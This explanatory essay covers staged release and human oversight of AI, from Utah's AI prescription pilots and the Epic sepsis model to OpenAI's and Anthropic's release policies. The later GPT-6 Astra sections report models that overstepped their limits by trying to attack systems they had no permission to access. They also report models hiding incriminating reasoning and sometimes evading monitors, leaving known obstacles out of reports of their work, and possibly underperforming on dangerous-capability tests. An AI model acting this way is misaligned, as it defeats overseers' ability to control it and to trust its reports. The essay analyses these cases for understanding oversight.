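Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, warned about *scope creep* in *JAMA Health Forum*. According to TechTarget, she argued that a vendor may be able to change an AI system significantly after an institution has accepted it, without the scrutiny it faced at first. The Doctronic agreement would allow such changes, since it provides for "continuous improvement" and for using clinical outcomes to train the AI. The version that starts to act without prior review may therefore differ from the one that doctors checked. A change control plan would address this, but those plans are for medical devices, and it is disputed whether Doctronic's system is one. The FDA told Politico that the matter was outside its purview, while some experts told the Associated Press that the company was doing something the agency regulates.

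Mello also found the contract unclear about who would be accountable if an error injured a patient. In its terms of service, Doctronic stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The May memorandum called for the state to remove the malpractice clause and lift the cap for renewals.

The programme also expanded on 5 October 2026, when Nolla Health began offering AI-generated acne prescriptions to people who had never been prescribed acne treatment. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that patients scan their faces with an app, which scores the acne, processes the patient's medical history and selects from eight creams and gels. Doctors review prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance and for the next 400 in weekly batches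 afterwards. After that, they check at least 10% each month.

Nolla's terms are tighter than Doctronic's in several respects. During the first stage, two independent Utah doctors must approve each prescription. To advance, the software must agree with doctors at least 95% of the time and must not miss any "hard stop", a condition such as pregnancy that requires it to refuse or hand over the case. Doctronic's 91% would fall below the agreement threshold, although the two figures describe different decisions and may not be directly comparable. A severe adverse event returns every prescription to full review. Nolla also met the licensing board before the state approved its pilot, and a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

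A different company went through a new review, so this is not quite what Mello warned about. The state also chose less serious cases when it gave the AI more authority. An unsuitable acne cream usually causes redness or peeling, while an unsuitable blood thinner can cause a fatal bleed. But choosing a first treatment is a larger responsibility than renewing one, and Utah took that step without published results from any renewals that AI had issued alone.

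Other pilots divide the risk differently. August AI will renew medicines for long-term conditions, starting with the lower-risk drugs on its list of about 148, FOX 13 News reports in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. Expect Fitness will use AI to assign diagnosis codes and draft exercise plans for women with pelvic floor problems, and physical therapists will review the plans at first, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). HealthDay notes that both companies need written approval before they reduce human oversight.

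KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that Nolla is already exploring birth control prescriptions and that its medical adviser hopes to accept patients from the age of 13. A good record with acne creams would be poor evidence for either expansion. Some contraceptive pills raise the risk of blood clots, so the software would have to identify women for whom they are dangerous. Zhao argues that researchers should tie any claim about a system to the place, patients, workflow and authority involved in testing it.

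### What a clean record can show

Suppose doctors review *n* renewals and find no serious errors. If each renewal has the same independent chance *p* of containing one, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest error rate that would still produce a clean record at least 5% of the time is the solution of (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

This is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, and the approximation 3/*n* is known as the rule of three. With no serious errors in 250 cases, the limit is about 1.2%, or one serious error in 84 renewals. The true rate may be far lower, but 250 cases are too few to establish that.

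| Clean cases | Highest error rate still plausible | Chance of a clean record if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 90% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 78% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 37% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | practically 0 |

Ruling out an error rate of 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 cases without an error. Whether that is necessary depends on how much harm an error does. A 1% error rate might be acceptable if the error is a cream that irritates the skin, but not if it kills the patient.

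Utah's move from 250 cases in total to 250 in each medication group made its gate much stronger, but the drugs within a group still differ widely. The published list sorts the medicines into nine classes. If the groups follow those classes, the heart and blood pressure group contains about 40 drugs, so 250 renewals would average about six per drug. Common drugs would account for most of the renewals, and some rare ones might not appear at all. The 250-case test would be the same for the five drugs that prevent blood clots as for the vitamins and laxatives. The May memorandum partly addresses this by proposing extra questions about bleeding and regular medical visits for people on three of the five.

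Safeguards for rare situations get even less testing. If only three of Nolla's first 100 patients are pregnant and the hard stop works for all three, the software could still, by the same formula, miss up to 63% of pregnant patients in the long run. The developer can test such cases more thoroughly by running the software on hundreds of invented patients, although real patients may describe their circumstances less clearly.

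Luck also matters more when many systems try to pass. A system that makes serious errors in 1% of cases has an 8% chance of getting through 250 cases without a serious error. Utah's slides mention about 40 new pilot proposals. If all 40 led to systems with that error rate, and each faced a 250-case gate, about three would pass. Repeated attempts by one company have a similar effect. If the company changes its system after each failure but the changes don't help, it has a 57% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

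All these figures assume that later patients resemble the first ones, that the software stays the same, and that reviewers notice every serious error. If reviewers notice only half of these errors, the limit after 250 clean cases rises from 1.2% to about 2.4%. The office acknowledges that the people who choose to use Doctronic may differ from other patients in unknown ways.

A gate can limit how much harm the next stage does, even if it doesn't prove that the system is safe. After *n* cases without a serious error, the rule of three puts the plausible maximum for the next *m* cases at about 3*m*/*n* such errors. After 250 clean renewals, that is 12 in the next 1,000. If those were also clean and the company then issued 100,000 more, the maximum would be 240. Keeping each stage to about four times the number of cases already completed would hold the maximum near 12, as long as every stage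 is clean and doctors review every case.

The calculation covers only errors that are detected before the next stage begins. A doctor can spot a missed drug interaction on the day of the renewal. Bone loss from months of unnecessary prednisone, a steroid on Doctronic's list, takes much longer to appear, so 250 clean renewals completed within a few weeks would give no information about it.

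## Monitoring and human oversight in use

A system can pass every gate and still fail later. *Monitoring* means collecting evidence about a system in use to detect failure. *Human oversight* means arrangements that let people review, correct, override or stop the system. If nobody at a hospital can withdraw its software, tracking the software's errors only records the harm. Doctors who can overrule the software also need to learn how its past advice turned out, or they have little basis for deciding when to overrule it.

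A doctor who approves each dose before the patient gets it can prevent individual mistakes but has to spend time on every case. Doctors who review a sample afterwards can estimate how often the system errs but do not protect the patients outside the sample. Suppose software renews 10,000 prescriptions a month and makes a serious error in one of every 1,000. If doctors check 5% of renewals, the lowest rate in Utah's plan for Doctronic, there is a 61% chance that they will see no serious error that month, although the software will make about ten. The power to stop the system protects later patients only if somebody notices a problem and can stop the system before they are harmed.

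### Drift, delay and feedback

A model can become less accurate even if nobody changes it. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026) lists changes in billing codes, laboratory equipment, patients and medical practice as causes of this drift, and gives the example of models built before COVID-19, which behaved unpredictably during the pandemic. Most medical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated. According to an analysis cited in *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models*, only about 9% of FDA-approved health care AI models came with plans for surveillance after release.

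Bhagavathula and Williams (2026), in *Making AI Safety Routine*, recommend that each hospital keep a register linking every version of a model to its use and its patients' outcomes. Zhao would also track what the system recommends, how often staff override it and whether the quality of its data has changed. These signals are useful because they are available immediately, while outcomes can take years. If a system treats 1,000 patients a month and its benefit shows only after a year, it will have treated 12,000 people before the first results come in. But the hospital would notice within days if the number of patients the system recommends for surgery suddenly doubled, though it could not tell from this alone whether patients were worse off.

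Monitoring is harder still when the system changes the outcomes that people use to judge it. Suppose software flags 100 of a hospital's 1,000 patients as likely to collapse. Without treatment, 50 of them would collapse, along with 25 of the patients it did not flag. Doctors treat the flagged patients and prevent 30 collapses. Only 20 of the 100 flagged patients then collapse, so the software seems to be right 20% of the time instead of 50%. It also seems to have caught 20 of 45 collapses, or 44%, when it identified 50 of 75, or 67%. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, warn that a hospital could abandon a good model for this reason.

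One remedy is to hide the software's output for a few randomly chosen patients, which gives a fair test but becomes hard to justify once doctors rely on the software. Ansari and colleagues instead propose correcting the figures:

true share of alerts that are right = observed share − *C*/*P*(*A*)

where *P*(*A*) is the proportion of patients flagged and *C* is the change in the overall risk of collapse that the software caused. In the example, *C* is −0.03 and *P*(*A*) is 0.1, so the corrected share is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. The method worked in simulations, but it requires a good estimate of how well the treatment works. It also covers only systems that make a single yes-or-no prediction per patient, and many hospital alarms update their predictions several times an hour.

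### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which supplied records software to more than half of American hospitals in 2021, released a model in 2018 that scored each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before independent researchers had published a thorough test. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) then tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Given one patient who developed sepsis and one who did not, the model scored the first higher 63% of the time. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, and guessing would achieve 50%.

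Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, a prevalence of 6.6%. The model raised an alarm in 6,971 stays, of which 843 involved sepsis. Its sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases it caught, was therefore 33%. Its specificity, the share of patients without sepsis for whom it stayed silent, was 83%. These figures determine how often an alarm is right:

share of alarms that are right = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

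= (0.33 × 0.066) / (0.33 × 0.066 + 0.17 × 0.934) ≈ 12%

Staff would have to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis. Even if the model caught every case at the same specificity, only 29% of its alarms would be right, because patients without sepsis were 14 times as common as patients with it.

The alarms added even less to what doctors already knew. Of the patients with sepsis whom the model flagged, only 183 had not received antibiotics promptly, or one for every 38 alarms. If checking each flagged patient took ten minutes, staff would spend more than six hours to find one person whose treatment was late.

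University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the lower accuracy of Epic's model partly to its objective. Epic's developers identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said the model therefore predicted sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later comparison of nine hospitals, in which the model did worse where sepsis was more common and more patients had cancer or several illnesses.

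Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits to four health systems. It did better than the first version at all four. The table gives approximate results per 1,000 visits, with the second version's alarm threshold set to catch 60% of cases at each hospital.

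| Hospital and version | Patients with sepsis | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, first version | 66 | 22 | 44 | 159 | 12% |
| Michigan, second version | 41 | 25 | 16 | 163 | 13% |
| Oregon, second version | 64 | 38 | 26 | 109 | 26% |
| MetroHealth in Cleveland, second version | 18 | 11 | 7 | 43 | 20% |

The two Michigan rows are not strictly comparable, because the researchers defined sepsis differently and the later figures include emergency visits. The later figures also leave out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour, before a blood count was available. At Michigan this excluded 30% of sepsis cases, so a hospital would miss more cases than the table suggests. Specificity was 96% at MetroHealth and 88% in Oregon, but a smaller share of MetroHealth's alarms were correct because sepsis was less than a third as common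 there. A hospital therefore cannot use another hospital's results to work out how many of its own alarms will be false.

Feedback may have made the second version look more accurate than it was. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered antibiotics and a culture, a test for infection. An alarm could prompt those orders and then be counted as correct. The recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the new version was introduced, which suggests that the effect was small.

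People can also take years to act on what monitoring finds. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan results, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version.

### The measure used for monitoring is a proxy too

Hospitals monitor software using measures that stand in for what they care about, and the choice of measure can change how well the software appears to perform. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran the second Epic model silently on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. When they used each patient's highest score, the model ranked 86% of pairings correctly and gave six false alarms for every true one. When they judged every score by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the model ranked 62% of pairings correctly and gave 24 false alarms for every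 true one.

The first method overstates the model's performance because it uses information that nobody has at the bedside. For patients with sepsis, it counts only the eight hours before the illness began and ignores earlier false alarms. The second method is closer to what a nurse experiences, but its result depends on the choice of an eight-hour window. Many hospitals silence repeat alarms to spare their staff. When the researchers simulated this, the second figure fell to 53%, barely better than guessing, probably because an early false alarm could silence a later correct one. A hospital that monitored only the number of alarms would have recorded an improvement.

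### Automation bias

People who review a machine's advice often trust it too much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as relying too heavily on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. A doctor may accept a wrong diagnosis from diagnostic software, or overlook a tumour because the software did not mark it.

Researchers can measure the first kind of error by deliberately giving people wrong advice. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 American hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute breathing failure from written cases and chest X-rays. The clinicians were right 73% of the time unaided. Their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from a biased model. Some also saw an image highlighting the parts of the X-ray the model used, which should have exposed the bias, but their accuracy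 still fell by 9.1 points.

Training people to use AI may not be enough for them to catch its errors. In a 2025 trial, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave six diagnostic cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Half of the doctors received ChatGPT advice that had been altered to include errors in three of the cases, and they scored 73%. The other half received the original advice and scored 85%.

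These experiments included far more AI errors than a good system would make. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a more realistic test, a randomised trial in which pathologists read lung samples with and without AI. The AI was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 readings, and it improved more readings than it worsened. In 12 readings (0.2%), the pathologist's error met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting the AI's mistake, which is one for every ten wrong predictions. If the AI's performance drifted until it was wrong in 20% of cases and pathologists still trusted it as much, such harm would affect about 2% of readings.

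Research has not established what makes automation bias worse. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reviews studies of inexperience, workload, trust and screen design, and finds inconsistent results for each. Even the evidence on time pressure is mixed, and the effect of time pressure may depend on the task.

### When a doctor with AI does worse than the AI alone

In 2024 Ethan Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 50 American doctors to diagnose written cases with GPT-4 or with their usual references. The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for the others. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors with the usual references. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two later randomised trials. In one, doctors with GPT-4 made better treatment decisions than doctors without it, but took longer. In the other, published in 2026, doctors made better diagnoses whether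 they saw the AI's opinion before or after forming their own. Doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either trial.

A doctor using an AI can do better than the doctor alone but worse than the AI alone. Suppose that out of 100 cases, both are right in 70, only the AI is right in 20, only the doctor is right in 5, and both are wrong in 5. The AI alone gets 90 right and the doctor alone gets 75. If the doctor wrongly overrules the AI in 10 of the 20 cases where only the AI is right, and rightly overrules it in 4 of the 5 where only the doctor is right, the pair gets 84 right. To beat the AI, the doctor has to be right in more than half of the cases where they overrule it.

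Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) pooled 106 experiments from many fields and found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The combination tended to beat both when people were better at the task than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

The medical trials only weakly support some readers' conclusion that hospitals should remove the doctor once the AI is better. The trials used written cases, which already contain the important findings because somebody has examined the patient and decided what to record. A doctor on a ward can notice that a patient is confused or has not mentioned a drug. The trials also measured average scores, and a doctor who lowers the average slightly might still prevent a rare fatal mistake.

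### Skill after months of using AI

Oversight depends on reviewers who could do the task themselves, and they may lose that ability if they stop practising it. In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

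The measure matters to patients because finding more adenomas lowers the risk of later bowel cancer and death. But the study did not randomise doctors or patients, so the patients examined without AI may have been different in the later period, or the rate may have varied with the season. A fall after only three months is an early warning, and the review found no other study that directly tested whether doctors' unaided skills decline. The software's benefit is also uncertain. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* notes that randomised trials favoured the software but more recent studies of ordinary practice have cast doubt on its effect.

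### AI as a safety net in Kenya

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult to check clinicians' work. The tool uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to read the record of a visit as a clinical officer types it. Clinical officers have less training than doctors and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The tool shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one. The clinician must acknowledge a red alert but still makes the decision.

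*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda had to change its tool several times before it was useful. An early version gave advice only when asked, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. While testing a later version, Penda ran the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. Penda also made red alerts about gaps in patients' histories rarer, because clinicians might learn to ignore red alerts if they saw too many.

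Korom and colleagues, some of whom worked for OpenAI, then compared 39,849 visits with and without the tool. Independent doctors who read the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in visits with the tool. Clinicians also seemed to learn from it, since the share of visits that initially triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35%. But about the same share of patients said they did not feel better, 3.8% with the tool and 4.3% without it.

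In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report a randomised trial that assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. They estimated that detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

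Clinicians with the tool wrote better records, and expert reviewers were more likely to approve of their diagnoses and treatment plans. Both measures are proxies for good care, and they may partly reflect the tool's own writing, because clinicians could copy its suggestions into the record.

A panel of Kenyan family doctors reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918 cases, and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Clinicians followed it fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the clinician's response was justified in only 284 cases. In visits that typically lasted 11 minutes, these clinicians' main problem was disregarding good advice, the opposite of automation bias. Telling hospital staff to be more sceptical to counter automation bias could make this problem worse.

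### AMIE under a doctor's supervision

Google's AMIE is a language model built to conduct medical consultations by text. In 2025 its developers tested a version that could question patients but not give them a diagnosis or personal medical advice. It wrote a summary, a proposed diagnosis and a draft message to the patient, and a primary care doctor edited these and decided what to send. In 60 scenarios with actors as patients, the developers compared it with nurse practitioners, physician assistants and doctors working under the same restrictions. Independent raters preferred AMIE's questioning and summaries, and the supervised process produced better decisions. Supervising AMIE also took doctors less time than a full consultation.

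This arrangement lets doctors spend their time on the decisions they have authority to make, but it was tested with actors, who answer from a script and do not get sicker if a diagnosis is wrong. As in Utah's prescription programme, the supervising doctor also had to rely on the questions the AI had asked.

### Conditions for effective oversight

Taken together, these results suggest that oversight works when reviewers have independent information, enough time, current skills, real authority and few enough cases.

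Reviewers need independent information because they can only catch errors that look wrong given what they know. Suppose software makes a serious error in 2% of cases and a reviewer catches 90% of those errors, so that 0.2% of patients are affected. If half of the errors instead come from a fact missing from both the software's data and the reviewer's summary, the reviewer cannot catch that half, and 1.1% of patients are affected. Phoning some of the patients would reduce that figure more than reading the summary twice.

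The more cases there are, the less time a reviewer can spend on each. A doctor who has six hours a day for reviews and needs four minutes for each can handle 90. If the software handles 9,000 cases a day, the hospital needs 100 such doctors to review them all. A single doctor would have 2.4 seconds per case. The usual solution is to send doctors only the cases where the software reports low confidence. This works if the software's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, but doctors then never see the mistakes it makes with high confidence. They therefore also need to review a random sample of the other cases.

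Reviewers get less practice at spotting errors as the software improves. If it is wrong once in 1,000 cases, a doctor who reviews 90 a day will see an error about every 11 working days. Weapons in luggage are also rare, so airports insert false images of them into X-ray scans to keep screeners alert. A hospital could similarly plant known errors and measure how many its reviewers catch. Working regularly without the software could maintain doctors' own skills, though nobody has yet established how much of this practice they would need.

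Anyone with the authority to switch a system off also needs a practical way to manage without it. Ideally, the hospitals that tested Epic's second model would have run both versions silently, but Wong, Currey and colleagues explain that this was not possible because the hospitals depended on the alarms for patient care. A hospital in that position may have the legal right to switch the software off but be afraid to. The person with that authority should also not be judged on how much money the software saves.

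Without these conditions, adding a reviewer may achieve little or even do harm. As the off-switch calculation showed, deferring to a reviewer who is wrong half the time can be worse than doing nothing.

### Work that reviewers do not understand

All of this assumes that a skilled person with enough time could recognise a mistake. A system for curing diseases might propose a drug with a mechanism no biologist has seen before. Reviewers could ask it for an explanation, but the clinicians in Jabbour's study gained little from explanations of a biased model. Zhao also warns that a plausible explanation given afterwards is not evidence of how a system reached its answer.

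Doctors have often used treatments without understanding how they work. They prescribed aspirin for some 70 years before John Vane showed its mechanism in 1971. The heart drugs in the CAST trial had a convincing explanation but killed people. Researchers can compare the lungs of patients on rentosertib with those of patients on placebo without knowing why an AI system chose the protein TNIK as the drug's target. For the question a trial is designed to answer, its result is better evidence than a reviewer's opinion of the mechanism.

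Trials reveal only the effects researchers think to look for, and understanding how a drug works helps them decide where to look. From the 1940s, doctors gave pregnant women a synthetic hormone called diethylstilbestrol to prevent miscarriage. In 1971, researchers linked it to a rare vaginal cancer in the women's daughters. A trial that followed the mothers only until birth could not have revealed this. If biologists know that a drug's target is also active in the heart, they can monitor patients' hearts, but if they know nothing about the target, they have to monitor more organs for longer and can still miss a harmful effect.

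Successful trial results also become less reliable when an AI system supplies many poor candidates, for the same reason that most sepsis alarms are false. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 drugs, of which ten work, and each is tested in a trial that detects a working drug 80% of the time and wrongly favours a useless one 2.5% of the time. About eight working drugs and 25 useless ones will succeed, so only a quarter of the apparent successes are real. A second independent trial of those 33 would leave about six working drugs and, on average, less than one useless drug. Repeating trials can therefore substitute for a good deal of understanding, but it takes years and thousands of volunteers. Laboratory tests that screen out bad candidates first would reduce that burden, provided that success in the laboratory predicts success in patients.

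The experiment must also be independent of the system it is checking. Bhagavathula and Williams point out that drug companies increasingly use AI to select patients, judge outcomes and look for safety problems in trials, and that drift in these tools can distort the results. A placebo group offers some protection, because a change in software that reads lung scans affects both groups. It offers less if the software consistently misses a side effect that only the new drug causes. A trial of an AI-designed drug needs at least as much separation as the Penda trial had, where the doctors who judged treatment failures did not know which clinicians had used AI and did not see its advice.

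Some actions cannot be tried on a small scale first. A gene drive is a genetic change designed to spread through a wild population, and researchers hope to use one to suppress the mosquitoes that carry malaria. They can study it in cages, but without the birds, fish and other insects that live alongside mosquitoes, and a release might be irreversible. If an AI system designed a gene drive that no ecologist understood, testing it in a larger cage or giving a doctor a stop button would not settle whether to release it.

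## Staged release of general-purpose models

Companies that make general-purpose models, such as the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, also release them in stages. The checks between stages mostly test whether a model could help cause a disaster, whereas a drug trial tests whether patients do better.

### From GPT-2 to iterative deployment

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a short prompt for several plausible paragraphs. The company worried that people would use it to mass-produce false news and spam, so at first it published only a small version with 124 million parameters. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full 1.5-billion-parameter model in November. OpenAI looked for misuse between releases and said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of any. By August two graduate students had built and published a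 model as large as the full GPT-2, so OpenAI's delay kept a model of that size from the public for about six months at most.

OpenAI could not reverse any of these steps, because it had published the model's *weights*, the parameters that training produces, and anyone who downloaded them could keep them. With GPT-3, in 2020, it kept the weights on its own servers and let customers send requests to the model. OpenAI could then watch how people used the model, change the model or cut off a customer.

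This kind of access allowed *iterative deployment*, OpenAI's term for releasing increasingly capable models one after another and learning from each. In 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that society needs time to adapt to AI and that no company can predict in a lab everything people will do with a model. In an update for a summit in Paris, OpenAI (2025) still named iterative deployment as one basis of its safety rules.

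Each step in the staged release of general-purpose models is a new model, and a single step can reach a huge number of people. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 as a "research preview", and two months later it had an estimated 100 million users.

### Thresholds that trigger safeguards

Since 2023 OpenAI has also tied its safeguards to what a model can do. The second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds in each of three areas.

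| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice real help in making a known weapon | Helps an expert create a dangerous new one, or makes one without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help |
| AI self-improvement | Equals a capable engineering assistant for every OpenAI researcher | Fully automates AI research |

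Before releasing a model that reaches High capability, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For a model that reaches Critical capability, it also needs safeguards during development, and it must halt further development until it has specified them. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the leaders.

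The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A chatbot that tells a man having a heart attack to rest at home crosses none of these thresholds, because medical advice falls outside all three areas. OpenAI deals with such harms through other safety work, but a model can pass the framework's checks without anyone having shown that it gives patients good advice.

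Anthropic's equivalent, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dates from 2023. It borrowed its system of levels from laboratories that handle dangerous microbes, and it originally committed the company to pause training if a model's abilities exceeded what the safeguards could handle. Such promises were once common. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development among the features that companies' policies shared.

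In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy around published safety plans and risk reports and dropped the pledge. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the world could end up less safe. That may be true, but the decision to release a model now depends partly on how close competitors are. Given the same test result, Anthropic could hold a model back in a year when it is far ahead and release it in a year when a rival is close, although the model would be equally dangerous in both.

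### GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach OpenAI's Critical level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), after Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and built working attacks from them.

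Read literally, the 2025 rule called for a halt until OpenAI had specified Critical safeguards. OpenAI instead continued smaller-scale work under tighter controls while it defined the new requirements, and on 28 August it restarted a large training run for future versions. Whether it followed the rule depends on when those requirements counted as specified, which OpenAI itself decided.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a limited set of organisations got the model on 3 September, and all paying ChatGPT users and outside developers were to follow "over the coming days". Access to its most advanced cybersecurity abilities widened more slowly, starting with a small group of testers. This slower release is much closer to staged deployment in medicine, because it limits dangerous use while evidence accumulates. However, OpenAI concedes that the extra checks will sometimes interrupt legitimate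 work, including work by people trying to fix security flaws.

OpenAI's evidence for releasing Astra included a test in which a model faced very hard or impossible tasks and could cheat by targeting systems it had no permission to access. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitoring software scans for signs of misbehaviour. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

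In late September OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company as saying the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it reported its work to users. This is good evidence that the gate can stop a model, since OpenAI gave up a planned release while competing commercially with Anthropic.

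GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's safety documentation, which rates the model Critical in cybersecurity and, for the first time in a public release, High in AI self-improvement. On most tests of whether it behaves as intended, the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, a weakness closely related to one that had helped to stop GPT-6.1. It may still be better than GPT-6.1 on this measure. Evidently, though, OpenAI does not require each version to match or improve on the last on every safety measure, which a medical device maker might promise to do in a change control plan.

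### How a model differs from a drug

Regulators approve a drug for an *indication*, a particular condition in a particular group of patients. The indication determines what a trial has to measure. A general-purpose model has no indication. The same system may check a contract, write software and explain a biopsy result within an hour, so no single trial could show that it works. Developers therefore test for the worst things it could do, which are fewer than its possible uses.

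Each stage also exposes far more people than a clinical trial, since even a phase 3 trial usually has at most a few thousand patients. Suppose a model makes a certain dangerous mistake once in a million conversations, and the organisations in its first stage have 200,000 conversations with it. The mistake has an 82% chance of never occurring in that stage. If the public then has 100 million conversations a day, it will occur about 100 times on the first day. A company that runs the model on its own servers can correct the mistake quickly once somebody notices it, but that could take months if the mistake delays a cancer diagnosis.

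By then the model may have changed. GPT-6.2 Astra came out 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, a gap shorter than the 12-week trial of rentosertib, the lung drug designed with AI. OpenAI's *Deployment safety*, a list of its safety documents, also shows October updates to two smaller models. A hospital that wants a year of evidence about one version needs a promise that the version will stay available and unchanged.

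When a developer publishes a model's weights, a hospital can download and test the model, keep exactly that version for years, and run it without sending patients' records to anyone. But publication creates a more serious problem, because the developer cannot recall the copies if it discovers a danger, and people who hold them can remove the safeguards. Drug companies, by contrast, can usually recall a bad batch from pharmacies, and patients eventually run out of the pills they have. Developers who want to publish weights can still release a model in stages by first offering access through their own servers, but they cannot undo publication.

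Unlike drugs, models can also behave differently when people test them. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor did. It scored slightly lower than its predecessor on OpenAI's basic biology tests, but one outside group found large improvements. thezvi suspects that the model recognised it was being tested and did worse as a result, deliberately or not. Nobody has shown this, and the groups may have measured different skills. Still, a low score on a test of dangerous ability is less reassuring if the model could have scored higher.

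### Who grades the test

OpenAI chooses its own thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides whether to release a model. A drug company also runs its own trials, but a regulator reviews the results and can refuse approval. Laws have begun to limit OpenAI's freedom, though neither California's law on advanced AI nor the European Union's code for general-purpose models involves anything like drug approval. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company's practices fit both.

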